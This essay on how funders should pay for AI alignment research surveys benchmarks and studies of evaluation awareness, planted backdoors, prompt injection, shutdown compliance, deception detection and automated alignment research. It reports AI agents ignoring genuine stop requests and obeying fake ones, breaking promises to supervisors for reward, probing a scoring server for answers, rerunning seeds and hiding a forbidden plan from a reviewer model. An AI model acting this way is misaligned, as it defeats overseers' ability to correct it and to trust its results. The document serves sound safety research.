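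Donnelly and colleagues studied whether it is possible to detect when a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The researchers could use the sign to identify which conversations the model had treated as tests. They applied three kinds of white-box tool to the model's internal activity from before the sign appeared, and none could reliably predict whether it would appear.

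That is discouraging, because the model relied on fairly obvious cues. However, the sign appeared on 99.7% of the questions from one multiple-choice exam and only 5% of HarmBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, so the experiment may show more about recognising exam questions than about recognising safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is more hopeful. It reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. But that activity may differ between the two kinds of prompt even if the model doesn't treat either as a test.

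Nobody knows how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. Donnelly and colleagues cite some experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it had little effect on their answers. Until this is clearer, good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence. Milestones based on what a model produces, such as a proof, are safer than those based on how it behaves, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on what the model was thinking when it wrote it.

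### Proofs, probabilities and planted faults

Formally verified software therefore does well on the criteria that are hardest for other problems to meet. A proof checker needs few resources and is hard to fool. But the milestones stop measuring progress as models improve. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 programming problems, each with a specification of what the program must do. Its creators reported that the best model wrote an acceptable proof on its first attempt for only 13.95% of them. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the problems into Lean, the proof language, and set AI agents to work on them. By October 2026, every current leading model could prove nearly all of a sample of ten, even at its lowest reasoning effort. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports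 that the best model had reached about 89% on DafnyBench, an older test of filling in missing parts of proofs.

These benchmarks mostly measure general capability and leave out the harder part, writing the specification. *P³* (2026) lists seven earlier benchmarks of this kind, and only two require the model to write the specification as well as the program and proof. Translation is another weak point. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that a language model translating a program into a proof language may change its meaning, so that the proof is about a slightly different program. Serbanuta and colleagues guarded against this by running their translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched.

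A sponsor could set a better milestone by naming a real piece of software, as DARPA did with its helicopter, and hiring people to attack the result. It could also test a specification directly by writing deliberately faulty programs and counting how many the specification accepts.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge provides an equally clear measure of progress on estimating rare behaviour from a model's weights. It scores programs rather than language models, so a more capable chatbot doesn't automatically raise the score. But the contest uses random networks, so it doesn't capture any effects of training.

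The best current measure for planted behaviour is *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. It has 56 versions of one open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. *AuditBench* plants each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and uses two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator questions a model and then makes ten guesses about what is wrong with it.

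The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool had a second AI model write many openings for the suspect model to continue, which raised the figure to 58.0%. White-box tools helped less, and one meant to push the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the figure to 22.3%.

Results varied widely around this average, depending on how the behaviours were planted. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the behaviours planted with documents. It helped much less with those planted through conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites similar evidence that results from white-box tools depend heavily on how researchers trained the test models, in ways that are hard to predict. A contestant who knew the training method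 could therefore build a tool that worked only on models trained that way.

AuditBench also gives the investigator ten guesses and includes no models without planted faults, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A sponsor could fix that by adding such models and allowing one guess. It would be harder to find out whether faults that arise by accident resemble planted ones, a question TrojAI also left open.

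### Attackers, overseers and off switches

Researchers who studied attacks on image classifiers could define success precisely. A classifier was robust if it gave the same answer when an attacker changed each pixel by up to a fixed amount. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) explains why success is harder to define for language models. The attacker can type anything, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful paragraph will get harmful text without having found a weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automated attacks still do worse than human attackers, so a defence that withstands automated attacks may look stronger than it is.

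AgentDojo, one of the SafeBench winners, avoids part of this difficulty and is probably the best measure available. Its software checks whether an AI agent carried out an attacker's hidden instructions and whether it still did the user's job, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit. But, as in DARPA's GARD programme, a good result covers only the attacks people have tried, so funders have to keep paying people to invent new attacks if a milestone is to last.

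Earlier experiments on corrigibility often used toy worlds. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, tested its method on agents moving around small grids and on one coding task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to real use. It cuts off the record of an agent's work at some point, inserts a request to stop, and tests what the agent does next. The agent can check a digital signature to find out whether the request is genuine. Elliott Thornley, who won the largest of the AI Alignment Awards, is a co-author.

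The 63,000 tests covered seven models, with six kinds of request made at ten points in each of 150 tasks. Agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third. The worst result was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some agents checked the signature, found it genuine and carried on. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it decided to finish its work quickly.

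In runs without signatures, Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests to stop in files that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped for only one fake request, but it ignored 23% of the genuine requests on one set of tasks. A prize that rewarded only stopping when asked would have gone to agents that anybody could switch off. A sponsor has to score ignored genuine requests and obeyed fake ones together, and give agents a way to distinguish the two kinds of request.

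Outside judges found the tests made from real programmers' sessions harder to recognise as tests than the ones made from benchmarks, which is encouraging. But ShutdownMod covers only whether an agent stops, not whether it would quietly disable the off switch beforehand, and philosophers don't fully agree on what corrigibility should include. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares several definitions. Under Thornley's, an agent should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it. The paper drops the second condition, because if an agent is about to cause a catastrophe, it may be better for it to encourage people to shut it down.

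Oversight of tasks too hard for the overseer is more difficult to measure, since the sponsor may not know the right answers either. Researchers get round this by using questions with known answers and a judge too weak to find them. They then compare the judge's accuracy with and without help, for instance from a debate between two stronger models. Experiments of this kind are the best measure so far, but their results don't yet agree:

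- In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people and failed to help weaker AI judges, though some of the debaters were only slightly stronger than the judges.
- *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average and made two stronger judges slightly worse.
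- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the system under supervision grew stronger.

The last result matters most, because the gap between judge and system will probably be much wider in the cases people worry about. Another objection, from Ren and colleagues, is that the question sets used in this field are ordinary capability tests. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reports a model's score on them, but it is weaker when researchers keep the judge the same and measure only how much the help adds. Ren and colleagues warn, however, that people tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

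### What a model knows, wants and ought to want

A model can be honest but wrong, so a test of honesty has to compare its statements with what it believes. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes how MASK, a 2025 benchmark with more than 1,500 examples, does this. The tester asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then pressures it to say something else. This is a clear improvement on TruthfulQA, which mostly rewards knowledge.

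In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind doubt that such contradictions are always lies. They point out that the pressure often comes from an invented scenario, which a model may treat as a part to play. Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes, in which case its new answer is sincere.

Models that their developers have trained to censor certain facts offer more natural examples, since nobody planted the behaviour for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking such a model whether its own answer was false worked well as a lie detector. Neither this method nor a white-box detector is likely to stay reliable once passing it becomes a target. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a tool for reading knowledge that a model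 withholds, and shows that a model can be trained to evade it.

Hidden goals that arise in training are harder still, because two models with different goals may behave identically during training. One might learn to do what its developers intend and the other to do whatever earns a high score from the grader, the program that evaluates its work. Nobody can tell them apart until the behavior that scores highest differs from what the developers intend.

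In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research created such a conflict by changing what a model believed about its grader. Stating the grader's wishes in the prompt is unreliable, because a model may suspect a trap. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers instead trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, while the other read the reverse. The documents never described a model acting on these wishes, so neither copy had an example to imitate.

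Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish its task. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model this way, from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

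The change in belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. A test that measured only the late version's 9% would have made it seem the more honest of the two.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified that party on short programming tasks. They also tried it on two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

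This is the best measure of a hidden goal so far, and it partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests, but it isn't ready to be a target. The evidence that training increased reward-seeking comes from one run, mostly on short coding tasks. The researchers had to adjust their documents a good deal before the method worked, so a low score could mean either that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. A developer paid for low scores would have little reason to find out which. Højmark and colleagues also worry that a more capable model might notice the change to its beliefs and hide its preferences. The method also finds only goals that someone has thought to include in the documents.

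Deciding what values to specify fails nearly every test. ETHICS measures whether a model can identify what people usually consider right, and larger models do this better. The nearest thing to a current measure is a scale in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), which gives a benchmark 0 if it treats the user's request as fixed and complete, and 2 if it rewards a model for finding out what the user means. The scale is useful, but it grades benchmarks rather than models, and it doesn't help when two users want incompatible things. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, observes that many harms exist only in relation to competing values and interests. Someone has to choose between those interests before a benchmark can score a model on such harms.

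### Does alignment have the concepts it needs?

Smith and colleagues think research on deception is held up by a lack of examples. Testing a lie detector requires cases where we know for certain whether deception occurred. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs based on a belief about what her opponent will think. The dangerous kind of AI deception resembles the bluff. A model that has learned to misbehave at a trigger phrase may be more like the opossum, though nobody can say so with confidence. Smith and colleagues suspect that for present models there may be no fact of the matter about what they believe or intend.

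If they are right, a prize for detecting deception would be premature, because the winning detector might reliably detect something other than deception. Similar doubts apply to simpler ideas. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether models have a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. HarmBench could measure such a tendency only if it exists.

Ren and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They call alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning safety, and want measurement to replace it. But half of the measurements they examined tracked the wrong thing, which is a reason for caution. Even so, people can learn what they meant to measure from a bad test. Speech researchers argued less about what qualified as progress once they shared a test that counted errors.

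Refusal testing is at least one example from alignment. Early tests counted how many harmful requests a model turned down, so a model that refused everything would have scored highest. Researchers then wrote harmless requests that looked dangerous and counted how many of those a model refused, which is now called "over-refusal". Desai and colleagues found that models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other, and that refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal were easier to tell apart than any other pair of concepts they examined. Developers can now measure and reduce over-refusal as a distinct problem. The fake requests in ShutdownMod may make a similar distinction possible for corrigibility, between obeying an operator and obeying anyone.

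In these cases, anyone could see the mistake once someone pointed it out, because people can recognise a harmless question or a forged order. Deception is different because nobody can tell what a model believes by reading a transcript. Shared tests will therefore probably help most with failures that people already recognise but haven't classified, and least with failures they can't see.

Højmark and colleagues suggest a way to measure some of the invisible cases. They defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, so they didn't have to decide whether the model really wants reward. Smith and colleagues also recommend varying a model's situation to see what its behaviour depends on, though they expect most of the difficulty to remain. Definitions like Højmark's are narrower than what people fear, but two laboratories that disagreed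 about a result could rerun the experiment.

### Matching the money to the problem

The grades in this table are rough judgements from the evidence so far.

| Problem | Can specify it first | Cheap to check | Survives optimization | More than capability | Carries to stronger models | Best way to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | programme, with an FRO |
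| Adversarial inputs | partly | yes | only with new attacks | mostly | partly | repeated prizes |
| Rare behaviour from weights | yes | yes | partly | yes | unknown | prize |
| Verified software | if the specification is sound | yes | mostly | no | yes | programme or prize |
| Oversight of hard tasks | partly | partly | unknown | if the judge is fixed | doubtful | programme |
| Reporting what a model knows | partly | partly | no | mostly | doubtful | grants |
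| Corrigibility | partly | yes | partly | probably | unknown | programme |
| Hidden goals from training | partly | no | doubtful | probably | doubtful | grants |
| Which values to specify | no | no | no | no | no | grants |

Prizes work best when an outsider can win without anyone having to trust a panel of judges. This is true of estimating rare behaviour, breaking defences, and building verified software if the sponsor has already checked the specification. For adversarial inputs, the sponsor should pay attackers each time a new version of a defence appears, because a single prize for an unbroken defence would go to the team whose attackers made the least effort.

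An ARPA-style programme is better where a test exists but needs frequent repair. AuditBench needs clean models and new ways of planting faults, and ShutdownMod needs cases where an agent could tamper with its off switch. A programme manager can add these while the programme is running, much as IARPA changed TrojAI's scoring rule, but a prize sponsor can't. In oversight research, the manager could widen the gap between judge and debater every few months and stop funding any method whose benefit disappeared. An FRO could supply the models that contain planted faults, and perhaps keep a private stock of real work sessions to make tests that don't look like tests.

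Grants are still the sensible way to fund research on honesty, hidden goals and values, where the next useful result is more likely to be a definition or an experiment than a higher score. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* allows for this with a separate area for designing benchmarks. A funder could also award retroactive prizes for tests that other people have adopted and failed to break. Researchers can often recognise a good test of honesty after a year of use, even though nobody can specify one in advance.

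Money alone won't be enough for research on hidden goals. Højmark and colleagues needed versions of o3 from the middle of its training. OpenAI doesn't release these, and the team had access only because some of its members worked there. University researchers doing similar work would need an AI company to agree to share such versions, and the funder should get that agreement before it pays.

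## What changes now that AI systems can do much of the research?

Grants, prizes and programmes began as ways to get people to do research. In 2026 AI agents, models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, took over a good deal of that work. They do best where a computer can check the answer, because they can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that pass. Research on problems with a sound automatic test is therefore far cheaper than it was a year or two ago, while the cost of research on other problems has changed much less.

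### Two million-dollar problems

By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a second, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The agents proved that the equations can break down, with the fluid becoming infinitely fast at some point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and that another model took 17 hours to translate it into the proof language Lean.

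An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars, which is more than the prize. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The Clay Institute's official statement of the problem, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, was probably more useful than the prize because it specified exactly what a solution had to show. The agents also had a nearly finished method to build on. Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, and the remaining step was to do this with a smooth force acting on the fluid. Few alignment problems have either an exact statement or a nearly finished method.

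In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no explanatory paper. The Lean FRO and the group that maintains Lean's mathematical library endorsed it the next day. The Lean FRO spends much of its time making software faster and error messages clearer, and this result shows that supporting the organization was worthwhile.

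The Clay Mathematics Institute will take much longer. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) defends this "unhurried" process and says that acceptance should come from understanding. Alignment funders must also decide whether a correct answer is enough or whether people need to understand it. A proof that nobody can follow is good enough for a verified firewall, as long as people understand the specification. It is much less useful for a theorem about when training produces hidden goals, because somebody has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real models.

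### Nine copies of Claude and a weak teacher

The clearest test of AI agents on an alignment problem is an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger model for an AI system more capable than its supervisors.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, one with about eight times as many parameters as the other. In the main task, a model sees two chatbot answers and has to say which one people prefer. The weak model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the strong model has to learn from those labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

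PGR = (S − W)/(C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after the weak model has trained it, and C is the ceiling, the accuracy the strong model reaches if it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A strong model that reaches 64.6% recovers 0.23 of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4% recovers 0.97. The score is negative if the strong model ends up less accurate than the weak model. The score is only reliable when the gap is wide. If the weak model were at 78% with the same ceiling, a chance difference of one percentage point in the strong model's accuracy would move the score by 0.5.

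Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. They then ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings. It could also submit its predictions to a separate server for scoring any number of times. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best method scored 0.97. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

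Wen and colleagues had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the people had. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. When free to choose their own steps, they tended to try an idea in a small test before running a full one.

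The comparison with people is less lopsided than the scores suggest, since the researchers were tuning known methods and the agents were free to invent new ones. More importantly, the agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results on two tasks that the agents had not worked on:

| Method | Judging maths answers | Judging code |
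|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best | 0.75 | worse than the weak teacher |

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. This method estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own leanings, then corrects the labels, trains on them and repeats. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. They suspect that they measured the strong model's leanings too crudely, and they tested only one method, so this is a weak negative result. But it is the experiment's only evidence about a model that people use.

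### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the weak teacher and trained the strong model to pick the most common answer to each maths question, because that answer was usually right. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and recorded which ones worked. Some trained the same model many times from different random starting points and kept the version that happened to score highest.

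In the most ingenious trick, an agent extracted correct answers from the scoring server. It submitted its predictions, changed one and submitted again. If the score went up, the new answer was right. The agent did this only for the five examples it was least sure of, but with unlimited submissions it could have worked through the whole test.

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game but did not foresee these tricks. They caught the tricks and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped little unless the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work, because under looser limits the agents just used their submissions more carefully. TrojAI's contractors could submit about twice a day, which might be far too often if agents were doing the work.

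### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

A follow-up in August 2026 answered some of these concerns. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and proposed 1,601 methods in all. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a full run cost up to $960 in model use, not counting the computers for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time would cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic pays.

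Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much the method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, then combined these figures with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its geometric mean is 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero. Agents could not see the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

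The best methods closed between 26% of the distance (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, the pursuit of a score at the expense of what the user wants). For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know existed. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the results did not carry over, which is a warning to anyone planning a prize with a single test.

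Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 tries. If 150 equally good methods each get a slightly random score, the top one will look more than two and a half standard deviations better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents who started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents who chose their own.

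The team also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the 72% achieved by the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was working towards that audit, while Anthropic's training presumably had many other aims. Nobody has tested whether the improvements survive further training.

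A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts. Most of it was resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents hid a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed their proposals. None of these attempts became a reported result. That is reassuring about this set-up, but the monitor was also a Claude model, and we don't know how much cheating it missed.

### Errors that nobody catches

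Both experiments concern problems whose solutions can be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) addresses the alignment research that can't be scored this way. It argues that if a developer uses each generation of AI to show that the next one is safe, the result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if none of the AI agents is trying to sabotage the work.

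Their argument starts with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more powerful one. If people train agents on these flawed judgements, the agents will learn to produce work that looks right to people, and the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

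Some of those mistakes will also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can read it. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents can also produce more work than anyone has time to read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

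A separate danger is that combining many sound results can still produce a wrong conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten studies has a 50% chance of detecting it if it is. A model that isn't scheming passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in a thousand times, so passing them all lowers the probability of scheming from 20% to about 0.02%.

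Suppose instead that all ten studies rely on the same assumption about how models work, and that there is a 10% chance the assumption is false. If it is false, none of the studies can detect scheming. The probability of scheming after all ten find nothing is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than without this shared risk. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions like this, so another thousand studies from them would hardly lower the probability.

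In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments showed they were wrong. Their mistake harmed nobody in the meantime. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a very powerful model is safe and deploys it, the harm may be impossible to undo.

Chen and colleagues reply that their work avoids this danger because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works. That is true of the methods, but people still chose the ten faults and the benchmarks, and judging whether those benchmarks are informative about a future model is as fuzzy as ever. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge fuzzy work. Bowkis and colleagues think this is possible, but point out that somebody would have to check that the training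 had carried over to the fuzzy tasks, which brings back the original problem of how to check those tasks.

### Theory and experiment as filters

The nonprofit Resolution is relying on automated research despite these objections. Its founders include two of Bowkis's three co-authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, so they know the objections well. Their answer is to check agents' work with both theory and experiment. A theory predicts what an experiment should find, and the experiment tests the theory, so a false idea has to pass both checks.

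How much this helps depends on why false ideas get through. If a false result has a 20% chance of surviving a proof and a 20% chance of surviving an experiment, and the two checks fail independently, it survives both 4% of the time. But if the same agent wrote the proof and the experiment around the same mistaken definition of honesty, the figure may stay near 20%. Resolution plans to have models from different companies check each other, which should help with quirks of a single model, but less with mistakes that all the models learned from the same human writing.

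Resolution doesn't claim that this solves the problem. Its founders say that their theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof would leave room for doubt, and that they aren't confident automation will work in time. Theory makes a real difference for claims that can be stated exactly, because agents can then be wrong only about whether the claim matters. On the broad judgement that a model is safe to deploy, Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument so far, because nobody has shown that any review method catches the errors they describe.

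That could be a goal for a funder. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents the notes from a finished research project, too recent to be in their training data, to see whether they reach the right conclusion. Both exercises have known answers, so an ARPA-style programme could run them as TrojAI ran its tests, and measure which ways of reviewing AI research work best.

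### When an entry costs almost nothing

Cheaper research draws more teams to a prize, which raises the cost of judging. In the worked example of a $10 million prize, an attempt cost $500,000, had a 10% chance of success and attracted 16 teams. If agents cut the cost to $20,000 and the chance of success stayed the same, about 500 teams would enter. If an expert needs 40 hours to judge each entry and is paid $150 an hour, the total cost of judging would rise from $96,000 to $3 million. Few alignment problems have enough experts to judge that many entries at any price.

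A sponsor whose problem has an automatic test is hardly affected, but other sponsors need some way to limit entries. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* bar direct submissions, which leaves the first round of checking to journals and other mathematicians. This works when the problem is famous and the sponsor is patient, but alignment researchers may not have years to wait. A refundable deposit would be quicker, but it would put off students.

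AI can help with the judging too. On the day that Alpöge announced his proof, a Stanford mathematician posted another author's draft proof of a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis, and within hours readers using several AI models had reported problems in it. Models are useful for rejecting bad entries this way, but a sponsor should be more careful about letting them approve good ones, since a reviewer built on the same model as the entrant may share its blind spots. Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result, and rejected the method if the code did something else. A sponsor could ask the same of entrants, so that people would at least know what they were judging.

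AI agents also weaken the best argument for small alignment prizes, that they find talented people. The Alignment Research Center ran its contest on eliciting latent knowledge mainly to find such people. A clever proposal was good evidence of a clever author then, but now it may show only that the author used a good model. A sponsor who wants to recruit could interview the finalists or ask them to defend their entries in person.

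### Paying for the question

For problems that agents can work on, a sponsor should start by running some agents. The $18,000 that Wen and colleagues spent is less than 0.2% of a $10 million prize. If the agents solve the problem in a week, the sponsor can keep the rest of the money. If they cheat, the sponsor finds flaws in its test before any contestant does. If they fail without cheating, the problem may deserve a prize, and the sponsor has a baseline for judging the winner.

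At $22 an hour, $10 million would buy about 450,000 agent-hours, enough to repeat the weak-to-strong experiment more than 500 times. No funder has 500 alignment problems that are ready for agents to work on. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, funders will often do more good by paying for problem statements, tests and computing than by paying for solutions.

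Writing a good statement takes skilled work even in mathematics. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, Reservoir's listing for a project that translates the Clay problems into Lean, marks two of them, the Hodge conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem, as incomplete and not yet valid targets. Mathematicians have had both problems in writing since 2000. Researchers who want to turn "the model never deceives its user" into something a computer can check have much more left to do, which is another reason to fund them with grants.

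Programmes and FROs need less adjustment. A programme manager can replace a test when agents have learned to beat it, and can drop work that companies are about to do anyway, as ARIA did when it cancelled its £18 million award. Fixing milestones for three years is now much riskier, since the third year's target may cost only a few thousand dollars to meet by then. An FRO that supplies new tests should see more demand for them.

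### Who has the strongest models?

OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that the public could not use. If a prize is open to everyone but one company owns the best tool, that company can win whenever it chooses, and others may not enter. A sponsor who only wants the answer shouldn't mind, but one who wants a wider field of researchers can exclude AI companies, or give all entrants the same model and computing budget, much as DARPA did in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The winning method might then be less useful for the strongest models, where alignment matters most.

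Contestants who rent a company's model may also worry that the company will use their ideas. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that he and Alpöge had solved several related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. In his statement, Buckmaster appears to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have seen and benefited from that work. OpenAI says that rumours of the pair's progress inspired its effort, and Quanta Magazine found that the parties gave different versions of events. Whatever happened, a sponsor that arranges model access for contestants should get the company's written promise not to read or train on their work.

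Money doesn't guarantee access to the best models either. Resolution predicts that companies will keep some of them private for long periods, so a funder may have to pay for a group's security as well as its computing.

### A good test is also good training material

A company can use an automatic score to train a model as well as to grade it. It can let the model attempt a problem thousands of times, reward the attempts that score well, and end up with a better researcher. Wen and colleagues have publicly released their weak-to-strong environment, data and code, and they point out that the agents' records, including failed ideas, would be useful for training future agents. An agent that learns to run alignment experiments also learns to run other machine learning experiments, and a way to train strong models on poor labels has obvious commercial value.

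A funder who pays for a public library of alignment problems may therefore speed up AI research in general. One more training environment probably matters little to companies that already have many, and it helps safety researchers outside those companies. A large, varied library with reliable scoring would improve capabilities more. It would also become less useful as a test, because a model trained on it could score well without being better aligned, and might learn what alignment tests look like.

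A sponsor can reduce both risks by publishing the problem statement and a few examples, keeping the program that generates new cases private, and scoring entries on its own computers. Outsiders would then find it harder to spot mistakes in the test, so the sponsor should first pay a few independent researchers to try to break it.
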